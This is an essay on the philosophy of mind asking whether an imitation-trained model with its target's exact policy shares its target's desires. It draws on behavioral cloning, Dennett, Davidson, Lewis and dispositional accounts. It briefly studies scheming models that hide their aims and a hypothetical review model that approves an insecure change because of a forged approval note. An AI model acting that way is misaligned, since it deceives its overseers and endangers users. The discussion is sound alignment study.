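# Does matched behavior fix what an AI system wants? Interpretivist and dispositional theories of desire

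## What does it mean for an imitation-trained system to match its target?

Imitation training is a machine learning method in which a model learns to produce the outputs that a chosen person or system, called its *target*, would produce on the same inputs. Engineers used the method for self-driving vehicles in the 1980s, and later for helicopters, robots and game-playing programs. The first stage of training a large language model works in much the same way, with the writers of an enormous body of text as the target.

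People act as they do partly because of what they want. If a model trained to imitate a person acts just as that person would, does it also want what that person wants? Several well-known theories in the philosophy of mind seem to imply that it does, because they tie a system's wants closely to its behavior.

Suppose an experienced engineer at a software company, the overseer, reviews every proposed code change before it reaches users because she wants their software to be secure. Over several years she writes tens of thousands of reviews, approving some changes and flagging others, such as one that lets an attacker read the password file. The company then trains a model on the changes and her reviews to write the review she would have written for a new change, and the model does this very well. One could describe the model as wanting secure software, as she does, or as wanting to write what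 she would write, with no concern for security. Both descriptions predict the same good reviews.

### Policies and the imitation loss

The technical term for a system's whole way of acting is its *policy*. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives a standard definition. A finite history is a sequence of states and actions, $s_0a_0 \dots s_n$, and a policy is a function from finite histories to probability distributions over the next action:

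$$\pi : \mathbb{H}_{\mathcal{F}} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$$

For a language model, the history is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A policy has an entry for every history, including those that never occur. A policy is defined only by its inputs and outputs, so two systems with very different internal workings can have the same policy.

The simplest kind of imitation training is behavioral cloning. As Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes it, the engineers record pairs of a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that the target took in it. They then adjust the model's parameters until the model gives those actions high probability. The target may be a human with a joystick, a hand-written program or another trained model, and the engineers need not know how it makes its decisions. The loss,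 meaning the penalty that training tries to reduce, is for each recorded pair

$$-\ln \pi(a \mid s).$$

If the model gave the target's action a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that ordinary language modeling is based on the same loss, summed over every step.

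Where the target's behavior varies, the copy does best by varying in the same proportions. Suppose the overseer would reject a certain borderline change 70% of the time. A model that rejects it with probability 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that rejects it with probability 0.9 does worse, at 0.76, even though it gives her usual verdict more often. The average loss is the target's randomness (its entropy) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the target's and is zero exactly when they agree. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes the goal of behavioral cloning as minimizing this divergence, and the formula doesn't refer to anyone's aims.

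### Why safety researchers care

Some plans for building trustworthy AI depend on an imitator inheriting the aims of its target. The clearest case is iterated amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei 2018) proposed for tasks too large for one person to perform or judge. A human expert answers a question by splitting it into subquestions and giving these to several copies of the current model. Engineers train the model to predict, on its own, what this slow team would answer. The improved model then replaces the old copies, and the cycle repeats. Nobody writes down an objective. It is implicit in how the human divides up questions and combines the answers, and the hope is that the model learns it while becoming competent. Yet Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained model will generally not follow the team's procedure,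 so it has to learn the goal from the answers alone. Their experiments showed that the training can work on five toy algorithmic tasks, but a hard-coded program took the human's place, so they could not show whether a model would inherit a person's aims.

### Match on tested inputs and full match

"The model acts as she would" can mean two things. *Match on tested inputs* means that the copy and target agree on the inputs someone has checked, such as 5,000 code changes that the company kept out of the training data. *Full match* means that they agree on every possible input history, so their policies are identical. Nobody can establish full match by testing, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ different inputs of just 100 tokens.

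Inputs that never arrive count too, because what a system would do is an ordinary fact about it, just as a glass nobody ever drops is still fragile. Engineers rely on such facts when they train copies. A copy makes small errors, which take it into situations the target never got into. Santana gives the example of a learner that misjudges a turn and ends up in a dead end that appears nowhere in the demonstrations. A policy can therefore have a low error on the expert's inputs and a large one on the inputs it meets when it runs by itself, as *Reinforcement Learning* explains. One remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the learner acts, the engineers record where it ends up, and the expert labels each of those situations with the right action. In a racing game with a human demonstrator, learners trained this way failed fewer laps than learners trained by cloning alone. The method works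 because the expert's policy already includes responses to situations she would never have entered, such as how to back out of the dead end.

The mathematical guarantees for imitation training stop short of full match. Foster and colleagues prove that if the model can represent only finitely many policies, a set $\Pi$ that includes the target's, then minimizing the loss on $n$ demonstrations gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

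$$D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\text{copy}}, \mathbb{P}^{\text{target}}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, which is zero only when two probability distributions are the same. With enough demonstrations, the copy gets as close to the target as one likes. But the formula compares distributions over the runs that each policy produces in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Even at a distance of zero, the policies need only agree on histories that have some chance of occurring there, and the copy could do anything on other histories.

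In the code-review case, such a history might be a change with an obvious security hole and a forged note in which the overseer approves it. Suppose no forged note ever appeared in training. The overseer would know that she never wrote the note, and would reject the change. A model with her skill that wanted secure software would reject it too. But a model that wanted to write what she would write might treat the note as excellent evidence of what she would write, and approve the change. These two models could agree on every input anyone has tested, but at most one of them fully matches her.

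Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* describes a plan to exploit this gap when a strong model may be scheming, meaning that it hides its real aims while appearing to cooperate. A second model is trained to copy the first on selected data. The hope, which the post calls speculative, is that this would yield something like a random draw from the many possible agents that behave alike on that data, most of which might not be schemers. Iterated amplification needs the copy to inherit the original's aims along with its behavior, but this plan works only if it doesn't.

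A full match is always relative to the inputs and outputs that the copy and its target share. The overseer reads code and writes reviews, but she also votes, argues with her sister and decides what to install on her own laptop. The model only receives and produces text. Its policy could be identical to hers as a reviewer and still cover only a small part of her life, and people normally judge what someone wants from much more than their work.

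### Belief, desire and what fixes them

Philosophers use "belief" and "desire" for states that are often ordinary. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude of regarding something as true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief mentions the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk. A desire, or want, need not involve longing. The overseer wants users' software to be secure even while she is thinking about lunch. *Desire* (Pettit, 1998) discusses an account that defines desire by its role of combining with belief to produce action. For example, the overseer rejects a change because she wants the software to be secure and believes that the change opens a security hole.

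Used this way, the words need not imply consciousness. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, applies them to AI systems in a deliberately lightweight sense, and classes belief and desire as "shallow" concepts, whose application depends little on how a system works inside. This classification matters to the dispute because if desire is instead a "deep" concept, sensitive to inner workings, a copy that matches the target's behavior but has the wrong machinery might lack the target's wants, or have no wants at all.

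People also often confuse the question of what makes it true that the model wants secure software with the question of how anyone could find out. A bank's ledger makes it true that an account holds $500, while a printed statement is evidence that it does. A philosopher who thinks that behavior fixes wants is treating behavior like the ledger. An opponent can accept that behavior is often very good evidence of wants but insist that, like the printed statement, it is only ever evidence.

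In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man named Karl as a physical system but nothing about his beliefs, his desires or what his words mean, and that we must work out the rest. Lewis uses this imagined investigation only to dramatize his question, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He warns that it is not a real-life task of finding out about Karl.

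Lewis, though, starts from far more facts than a policy contains. They include every particle inside Karl, his whole physical history, and what would happen to him under other conditions. One can agree with Lewis that two physically alike Karls must want the same things, and still deny that an overseer and a neural network with the same policy must want the same things, since physically they have almost nothing in common.

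The two questions can also have different answers. Someone who thinks the full policy fixes what the model wants may still regard 5,000 test reviews as poor evidence, because they sample so little of the policy. And someone who thinks wants depend on internal mechanisms may still trust behavior as a guide to what other people want, because other people's mechanisms resemble their own.

### The claim under examination

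In the code-review example, the loss scored the model on writing what the overseer would write, but that does not seem enough to show that this is what the model wants. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) discuss a closely related argument, that a language model does nothing but predict tokens because training minimized its errors in predicting the next token. They call this the redescription fallacy and reply that the objective that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does. The same seems true of wants. The overseer's teachers once graded her on giving the answers they expected, and she came out of it caring about security. But the fact that her reviews come from a concern for security does not by itself show that a copy's reviews do too.

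So the example requires a theory of what wanting is. Such a theory might support the claim that *if a model's policy is identical to its target's, then the model wants what the target wants*. This claim concerns what fixes a want when the two policies fully match, and leaves open how anyone would learn that they do.

Three families of theory might support it:

- The intentional stance, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which a system has the beliefs and desires that let an observer predict it well by treating it as rational.
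- Radical interpretation, which Lewis and Donald Davidson developed in different versions, and on which the right beliefs and desires are those that make the best overall sense of the subject.
- Dispositional accounts, on which to want something is to have a disposition to act in certain ways, or on broader versions also to think and feel in certain ways.

The first two are forms of *interpretivism* (also called interpretationism), the view that to have a belief or desire is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Interpretivism does not automatically rule out AI systems. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that it allows even very simple creatures to have attitudes and requires neither consciousness nor intelligence. The narrowest dispositional account looks the most favorable to the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of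 Philosophy's entry on desire illustrates it with Nora, who wants tea because she is disposed to get herself some, while her warm feelings about tea are a side effect. The entry calls this the most widely held theory of desire. Rival theories would support the claim much less. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, lists one that makes pleasure the essence of desire and another that makes desire a matter of learning from reward. A model could have the overseer's exact policy as a reviewer without either pleasure or learning from reward.

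## How do the intentional stance and radical interpretation say wants are fixed?

Interpretivists disagree about which facts the correct interpretation of a system must fit and about what makes one interpretation better than another. Whether two systems with the same policy must want the same things depends on both points.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. On the *physical stance*, the player would use the state of every component and the laws of physics to calculate which move the computer will print. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. On the *design stance*, the player would learn the program, assume that every part works as it should, and follow the instructions by hand. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for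 even their designers to do this. On the *intentional stance*, the player instead works out the best move available, given the rules and the goal of checkmate, and expects the computer to make it.

The easier stances carry more risk of error. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, but only if the clock works properly. Predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires physics. The intentional stance also assumes that the design is good. A chess player who expects a program to make the best move will be wrong if the program tends to give away its queen.

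Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, breaks an intentional prediction into steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to desire, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

An observer starts by crediting the system with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. If someone watched a colleague load a gun, the observer assumes that they believe it is loaded and would not easily accept a claim of ignorance. A false belief needs a special explanation, usually one that involves true beliefs. For example, a man may believe a falsehood because he correctly believes that a clever friend told him it was true. For desires, the observer starts with survival, food, comfort and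 the absence of pain, then adds whatever the system believes is good for it or a means to something else it wants. Language makes much more specific desires possible. It is hard to see how a creature without language could want a two-egg mushroom omelet. The observer also assumes perfect rationality at first and lowers the estimate as the system makes mistakes.

In the code-review example, the overseer can read code, so she believes that the change exposes the password file. Her job is to protect users and she has no reason to wish them harm, so she wants the software to be secure. An observer who attributes this belief and desire to her predicts that she will reject the change, and she does. Attributing the same beliefs and desires to the model predicts its reviews equally well. The rival description, on which the model wants to write what the overseer would write, also gives the right predictions,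 but the observer must first work out what she would write. The practical way to do that is to treat her as wanting secure software. If the model's policy fully matches hers, this extra step never improves the predictions.

For Dennett, any system whose behavior the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense, and it believes and wants whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it. This gives a direct argument that a perfect copy wants what its target wants. The copy's reviews match the overseer's, so the interpretation that best predicts her reviews also best predicts the copy's.

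### Are the patterns real?

Dennett denies that a lectern is a believer because attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. One could say that the lectern stays put because it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to remain there. But everyone already knew that it would stay put, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with an objection to that answer. Martians who were good enough at physics could predict every human movement particle by particle. The intentional stance would add nothing to their predictions, so to them people would be like lecterns, and whether a person wants anything would depend on who is watching.

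Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact motions of his fingers. But he could have placed the same order with countless other motions, or another person could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see what all these possible orders have in common has missed a pattern in the world. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

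Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses information theory to say what makes a pattern real. Take a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, where each row alternates ten black dots and ten white ones, so that the whole picture shows five black squares. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, while "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer. Now let noise flip some of the dots. A sender can still give the rule and then list the exceptions. If each dot has a probability $q$ of flipping, the list needs on average at least

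$$900\,\big[-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\big]$$

bits. This is about 73 bits when $q$ is 0.01 and about 730 when $q$ is 0.25. When $q$ is 0.5 it is the full 900, and the rule saves nothing. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found it. Beliefs and desires are noisy patterns of this kind in what people do.

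He moves from dots to minds with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule about how many of their neighbors are on. In principle, someone could arrange roughly ten trillion cells into a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer could predict the grid's behavior by applying the rule to all those cells for hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move. The chess prediction will sometimes fail, because the program may blunder, but it takes far less work.

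On this view, the pattern is in observable behavior. The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagrees, holding that beliefs and desires are real only if the brain contains a matching pattern of structures. Dennett thinks that such structures may exist but that wants don't depend on them. To show that a pattern can lack a matching source, he produces bars like those in the dot picture by a different process. He scatters black dots around five centers, then repeatedly recolors small groups of neighboring dots to match the majority in each group. Bars appear even though the process never starts from clean bars and adds noise. By the same reasoning, a neural network could share the overseer's wants without containing anything that resembles what goes on in her head. Dennett also accepts that two conflicting patterns can be equally real in one person's behavior, and that no deeper fact then settles which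 one gives the person's true desires.

### Does Dennett reduce wants to behavior?

If predictable behavior is all there is to wanting, Dennett seems to have reduced wants to behavior. Some of his writing suggests instead that wants are a convenient fiction. In 1971 he said that calling a chess computer an intentional system does not mean that it really has beliefs and desires, only that attributing them helps to explain and predict its moves. *The Intentional Stance*, a teaching page from Lancaster University, explains the view similarly and sets aside whether the system really has purposes. By 1981 Dennett was calling himself a realist of a sort because, he argued, the success of attributing beliefs and desires to predict behavior is an objective fact.

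Yet Dennett also criticized behaviorism, the attempt by B. F. Skinner and others to explain behavior without mentioning beliefs or desires. Skinner put rats in boxes where pressing a bar brought food, and found regular links between stimuli and bodily movements. Dennett argues that these experiments only hide the animal's desires, because the box leaves it one sensible thing to do. Suppose a mouse has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose, and the experimenter moves the bar an inch farther away. If the stimuli were linked only to particular movements, the mouse would take four steps and jab its nose into the air. We would expect it to take a fifth step instead, because it wants the food.

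Behaviorists could define the response by its effect, such as the bar going down. Dennett replies by imagining a man rewarded for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures. If the training had linked his response to the longer picture, he would be immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads distort how long two lines look. But he will press the button under the line he believes is longer.

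One also cannot define a want by listing the behavior that goes with it. Unless a man wants to stay dry, his standing under a tree does not show that he believes it is raining. And unless he believes that the tree will shelter him, standing there does not show that he wants to stay dry. If he says the tree will shelter him, that is evidence of his belief only if he wants to tell the truth.

These arguments count against translating wants one at a time into movements. The whole pattern of behavior, judged by what would be rational, could still settle the whole set of wants, and Dennett avoids the circle by taking this view. He holds that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances, so their words and actions are good evidence overall, even though no single action is. He rejects Skinner's attempted reduction but still holds that wants depend on behavior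 in a looser way, and the argument about perfect copies requires only this looser dependence.

A system's inner workings are secondary to its behavior. Dennett expects a system whose behavior is as varied as a person's to be very complex inside, but he thinks an internal state counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating behavior.

A system's connections to the world matter more. Dennett playfully grants a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but notes that the same mechanism with a different sensor and switch could control the water level in a tank. Its policy would still map the same electrical signals to the same electrical signals, but its "beliefs" would be about water. The more a system can sense and do, the fewer other connections it would work with, and the more specific the content of its beliefs and desires becomes. The code-review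 model receives and produces only text, but a policy for reviewing software in such detail could hardly run a water tank. On Dennett's account, whether this is enough for the model to want something about real users and their passwords is a matter of degree.

### Davidson's radical interpretation

Davidson's interpreter has to understand a speaker whose language, beliefs and desires are all unknown. Suppose an interpreter who knows no English watches the overseer write "reject" beside some of the changes. The word might mean that the change should stay out, in which case she wants secure software, or that it should go in, in which case she wants break-ins. Both readings fit what she wrote. The interpreter could work out what she wants by knowing what she meant and believed, but he doesn't know either.

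Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, approaches this through a simpler problem with two unknowns. People choose an option partly because of how much they value its possible results and partly because of how likely they think those results are, so a choice by itself reveals neither. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, found a way to separate them. Suppose a woman prefers outcome $A$ to outcome $B$, and let $p$ be a proposition that she doesn't care about for its own sake. Offer her a choice between "$A$ if $p$ is true, otherwise $B$" and "$B$ if $p$ is true, otherwise $A$". If she is indifferent, then, with $x$ as her degree of belief in $p$ and $u$ as the value she gives each outcome,

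$$x\,u(A)+(1-x)\,u(B)=x\,u(B)+(1-x)\,u(A).$$

This simplifies to $(2x-1)(u(A)-u(B))=0$, and since she values $A$ and $B$ differently, $x$ must be ½, so she treats $p$ like a fair coin toss. If she is indifferent between a third outcome $C$ for certain and a bet on $p$ that yields $A$ or $B$, then $C$ is halfway between them in value. With more bets of this kind, we can build a full scale of her values and use it to work out how likely she thinks any other proposition is.

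In a real experiment, though, the subject hears or reads descriptions of the bets, and the experimenter assumes that they both understand those descriptions the same way. Davidson drops this assumption. His interpreter starts with which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true, and which events in the world cause that preference. The interpreter can know this without knowing what either sentence means. Because the speaker's preference results from her beliefs, her desires and what she means by the sentences together, Davidson hopes to work out all three from a large enough pattern of preferences. Preferring a sentence true is already a psychological attitude, so he is not defining wants in terms of bodily movements, and he doubts that anyone could.

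Davidson's *principle of charity* rules out the interpretation on which "reject" means "let it in". It tells the interpreter to find the speaker largely rational and her beliefs largely true. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, explains that Davidson later separated the principle into two parts, coherence among the speaker's attitudes and correspondence between her beliefs and the world. The overseer could not be credited with believing that there is a gun in the drawer unless she also believed that guns fire bullets, that drawers open, and much else. Even to recognize a mistake, the interpreter needs a background of beliefs that make sense. If "reject" meant "let it in", the overseer would want break-ins but change her own passwords and apologize to users after an attack, and the interpreter would have to treat much of her life as unreasonable.

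Some psychologists object that experiments show that people are irrational. In a well-known one, subjects see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an odd number on its back. They should turn over the E and the 4, but many turn over the E and the 5. Ludwig replies that the experimenters could identify this error only because they already assumed that the subjects understood the instructions and were trying to answer. The results may show that people fall short of some standard of reasoning, but not that they could be largely irrational and still have beliefs and desires.

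Davidson's interpreter also needs to see what the speaker is responding to. Davidson makes this point against Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a computer thinks by questioning it through a terminal. He objects that the questioner sees only sentences on a screen, which may show a perfect command of English even if the programmer, not the machine, connected them to things in the world. To find out whether the machine means anything, an observer must watch it respond to objects and events that the observer can also see. Davidson still accepts judging the machine from the outside, and he thinks a friend who turned out to be made of silicon would still be a person.

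Davidson also thinks that what a machine means by a word depends on its history. Someone who has met only creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't dogs might call them "dogs". When he sees a real dog and says "That's a dog", he is disposed to speak as everyone else does, but his word means something different and he has made a mistake. Davidson concludes that a computer with no experience or memory of dogs doesn't mean *dog* by the word, however reliably it produces the sentence.

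The overseer learned what a password is by using passwords, and perhaps by having one stolen, while the model learned from text. A Davidsonian interpreter who had only the model's reviews could not tell whether the model means anything by "this exposes the password file", and so could not tell whether it wants anything, even if its policy were identical to the overseer's. If the company let the model watch live systems, repair them and see the results of attacks, the interpreter would have more evidence. It is unclear how much like a person a thing must be to have thoughts, and Davidson treats this as a matter of degree.

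### Lewis and the problem of Karl

Lewis's problem starts with one known, $P$, the complete physical truth about Karl. The three unknowns are Karl's beliefs and desires as an outsider would express them ($A_o$), the same beliefs and desires as Karl would express them ($A_k$), and the meanings of Karl's sentences ($M$).

Lewis links them through a "general theory of persons", the platitudes that everyone accepts about how people's beliefs, desires, words and actions fit together. Something counts as Karl's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to these platitudes. It is a very well confirmed empirical fact that almost every human being has such a system. There is no comparable fact about neural networks, so whether the code-review model has wants at all depends on whether a conforming system can be found for it. Lewis keeps specialist science out of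 the theory because words like "desire" belong to everyone, and redefining them scientifically would change the subject. He turns the platitudes into six principles.

The *Principle of Charity* directs the interpreter to represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, which in practice means what the interpreter would believe and desire in Karl's place. Lewis makes allowance for Karl's different life. There should be a single method $I$ of learning from evidence, and a single set $V$ of basic values, that approximately fit both people:

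$$I(\text{interpreter's evidence}) \approx \text{interpreter's beliefs}, \qquad I(\text{Karl's evidence}) \approx \text{Karl's beliefs}$$

$$V(\text{interpreter's beliefs}) \approx \text{interpreter's desires}, \qquad V(\text{Karl's beliefs}) \approx \text{Karl's desires}$$

If Karl has read only forged newspapers, then under this version of charity we attribute to him the false beliefs that anyone would have formed from them. The fit is only approximate because training can also change how a person learns or what they basically value. For example, Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel.

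The *Rationalization Principle* requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hopes to spell this out with decision theory, so that no alternative open to Karl had a higher expected utility, given his beliefs and desires, than what he actually did. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, reads Lewis as equating rational behavior with maximizing utility. By "behavior" Lewis means raw movement. This includes Karl's fingers moving along a certain path but not his signing a check, because signing already involves an intention.

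Charity can rule out some of the desires that rationalization allows. Suppose rejecting a code change causes a delay with disutility 1, and approving it leads to a break-in with probability $r$ and disutility $L$. Rejecting the change maximizes the overseer's expected utility whenever $rL>1$. She might think a break-in is 10% likely and as bad as 50 delays, or 0.1% likely and as bad as 5,000. Either combination would rationalize her rejection. Charity favors attributing to her the probability that her evidence supports. If about one in ten such changes has led to a break-in, she probably believes the probability is close to 10%, in which case her rejection shows that she considers a break-in worse than about ten delays.

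The other four principles concern Karl's language. By the *Principle of Truthfulness*, if a word of his means that a lion is present, he should normally want to say it only when there is a lion, believe there is one when he hears it, and expect the same of those he talks to. By the *Principle of Generativity*, a finite and reasonably simple set of rules should give the meaning of all his sentences. By the *Manifestation Principle*, the sentences Karl is disposed to utter should normally express his beliefs, unless he has a reason to deceive or keep a secret. By the *Triangle Principle*, his beliefs and desires must be the same whether they are expressed in his language or the interpreter's.

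Lewis compares three ways to apply these principles. The first, borrowed from Davidson, starts with a charitable guess about Karl's attitudes, uses his speech to find out which sentences he believes, adjusts beliefs and meanings together, and only then revises his desires to fit all his behavior, repeating these steps until the answers settle. Lewis objects that this relies too heavily on speech as a display of belief. He prefers to start with charity and rationalization, which fill in $A_o$ completely from Karl's behavior and life history, treating speech as just another kind of behavior. Truthfulness and generativity then yield the meanings, and the Triangle Principle supplies $A_k$. If neither method works, the interpreter can try to satisfy all six principles at once. This would be hopeless in practice, but Lewis cares only about which solutions satisfy the constraints.

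An interpreter following Lewis's preferred order would ask why the code-review model produces the string "reject" before asking what the string means. Applying the principle of charity, the interpreter would lean toward answering that the model wants secure software, since most people who knew what break-ins do to users would want to prevent them. But the model's life history consists of training that pushed its outputs toward the overseer's, and Lewis allows that training can alter basic values. We have little common-sense knowledge of how this sort of training affects them. The model also has no behavior apart from its text, whereas Karl reveals much of what he wants without speaking.

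### Behavior or every physical fact

Davidson and Lewis give their interpreters different evidence. As Ludwig describes it, Davidson's radical interpreter relies on what anyone can know about speakers in general and on publicly observable behavior. Lewis's interpreter has every physical fact about Karl, the person being interpreted, including facts about what happens inside him. Interpretivism alone therefore does not entail that behavior fixes wants, since an interpretivist could hold that the correct interpretation of a system must also fit what happens inside it. Even an interpreter who uses no internal facts may use evidence that a policy does not contain, as Davidson's interpreter uses the speaker's surroundings and history.

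Two neural networks could review every change exactly as the overseer would, while running on identical computers at the same company after training on the same data. One works out whether a change is safe and rejects it if it isn't. The other uses a detailed internal model of the overseer to work out what she would say, and writes that. Davidson's interpreter could examine the networks' behavior, surroundings and history and would have no grounds for attributing different wants to them, and neither would an observer who took Dennett's intentional stance. Lewis's interpreter would know that the two networks work differently, because $P$ includes the patterns of cause and effect among their internal states.

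Whether that knowledge makes a difference depends on the principles. The six that Lewis lists use $P$ only for behavior, dispositions to speak, and a life history of evidence and training. As they stand, they would assign the two networks the same wants. But Lewis says he may have overlooked important principles. If anyone proved that two different sets of beliefs and desires could fit all the constraints perfectly, he says, he would conclude that a constraint was still missing. A new principle would have to come from common sense. "Only things with neurons have wants" probably wouldn't qualify, since it is a hypothesis about biology. "What someone wants must be part of what makes them act" might, and an interpreter would have to look inside the networks to apply it. Lewis returned to the importance of inner workings in a later postscript to the paper.

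## What is a desire on a dispositional account?

On a dispositional account, a person who is disposed to get herself tea wants tea, even if no interpreter could make overall sense of her. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing* that the most popular dispositional accounts, like interpretivism, require no particular structure inside the system, which matters for AI. But philosophers disagree about which dispositions count, and a perfect copy has the same desires as its target on only some of their definitions.

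### The main definitions

Schroeder's entry on desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts with the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but can't be bothered to go shopping. She isn't trying to get a mango, so wanting can't be the same as trying. But she would get one if it were easier, which suggests the simple theory that an organism desires P if it is disposed to act so as to bring P about. However, a woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, and she doesn't want to. Most defenders therefore say that an organism desires P if it is disposed to do whatever it believes would probably bring P about. This version doesn't imply that the woman wants to stutter, because she has no tendency to do whatever she thinks would make her stutter.

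Robert Stalnaker, in his book *Inquiry* (1984), defines desire and belief together. Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, sets out the two definitions, which amount to this:

- A person *desires* that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make P true if all her beliefs were true.
- A person *believes* that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if P and her other beliefs were true.

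The "if" clauses allow for mistakes. Suppose the overseer in the code-review example rejects a change that would have fixed a security hole because she misreads it and thinks it opens one. Her decision leaves the software less secure, but it would have helped if her belief had been true, so she still counts as wanting secure software.

Stalnaker's definition seems to count too many things as desires. The overseer knows that rejecting a change delays the release, so she is disposed to act in ways that tend to cause delays, and the definition seems to imply that she wants them. The definition with "whatever it believes" gives the better answer, that she doesn't, because she has no tendency to cause delays in other ways, such as unplugging a server. A defender of Stalnaker could reply that the disposition has to persist as her beliefs change. Her disposition to cause delays would not, because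 she would go on rejecting insecure code even if she learned that rejections no longer delayed anything. On this reading, the two definitions are close.

Michael Smith, whom Schroeder credits with a very clear statement of the belief-sensitive theory, explains desire by its *direction of fit*. A belief is like a statement, which is at fault if it doesn't match the world, while a desire is more like an order, which people carry out by changing the world to match it. Smith explains this difference in terms of dispositions. When a person perceives that P is false, a belief that P tends to go away, but a desire that P tends to persist and to dispose her to bring P about. When the overseer notices a security hole in a code change, she stops believing that the code is secure but still wants it to be, so she rejects the change.

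Philosophers disagree about what direction of fit literally is. Some think it means that beliefs ought to fit the world and the world ought to fit our desires. Smith's version suits the claim about perfect copies better, because a policy specifies only what a system would do, not what ought to be the case.

### Defining belief and desire through each other

Nobody can apply one of Stalnaker's definitions without already having applied the other. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the equations $x+y=10$ and $x-y=4$ each contain both unknowns and together have exactly one solution. But the definitions may be more like a single equation with two unknowns, which has many solutions.

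Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, argues that a person's dispositions to act don't settle what she wants. The overseer's rejections leave open what she wants, just as the meaning of "reject" was open for Davidson's interpreter. She may want the passwords to stay secret and believe that rejected changes stay out, or want thieves to get them and believe that rejected changes go live. Adding more of her dispositions doesn't help, in Speaks's view, because one can always adjust the beliefs and desires together to fit them.

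Stalnaker agreed that so much indeterminacy is implausible, and he used a further condition on belief to prevent it. A state counts as the belief that P only if, in good conditions, the person would be in that state only when P was true, and because P (or something that implies P) was true. Stanley compares this to the way a tree's rings indicate its age. The overseer is in her state because she has watched rejected changes stay out for years. Her state has no similar connection to rejected changes going live, since rejected changes don't go live.

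Speaks doubts that Stalnaker's conditions are enough, because plenty of states indicate things without being beliefs. He imagines a bald outfielder who has lost his hat and is running toward the fence with his glove out. A state of his brain indicates that the ball will come down near the fence. But the ball is actually about to hit him on the head, and the light reflecting off his scalp indicates that. So he may believe that the ball is heading for the fence and want to catch it, or believe that it is about to hit him and want to be hit while running. The first is obviously right, but the conditions allow both. Requiring that the indicating state cause the man to run would rule out the shine on his head, but Speaks considers this a partial solution at best.

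On the two behavioral definitions alone, a copy with the overseer's policy has the same wants as she does, and where her behavior doesn't settle what she wants, the copy's wants are unsettled in the same way. Stalnaker's extra condition removes this guarantee, because systems with the same policy can have states with different causes. Stalnaker didn't mean to exclude minds unlike ours, since he thought that two agents could share a belief even if they represented it in radically different forms. The text that the model learned from may carry enough information about break-ins to meet his condition, but whether it does depends on what caused the model's states as well as on its policy.

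### Narrow and broad accounts

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) says the circle would matter only if he were trying to replace all talk of beliefs with talk of something else. He is instead trying to say when it is right to describe a person as believing something, and he is willing to mention her other beliefs and desires in doing so.

Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief is disposed to go to the fridge when she wants a beer (behavior), to conclude that there is beer in the house (thought), and to feel surprised if the fridge is empty (conscious experience). Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster a *dispositional stereotype*. A person who fits all of it has the belief and one who fits none of it doesn't, but no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. He extended the account to attitudes in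 general in *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* (2013). *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) holds that to want something is to be disposed to act and react in a characteristic pattern.

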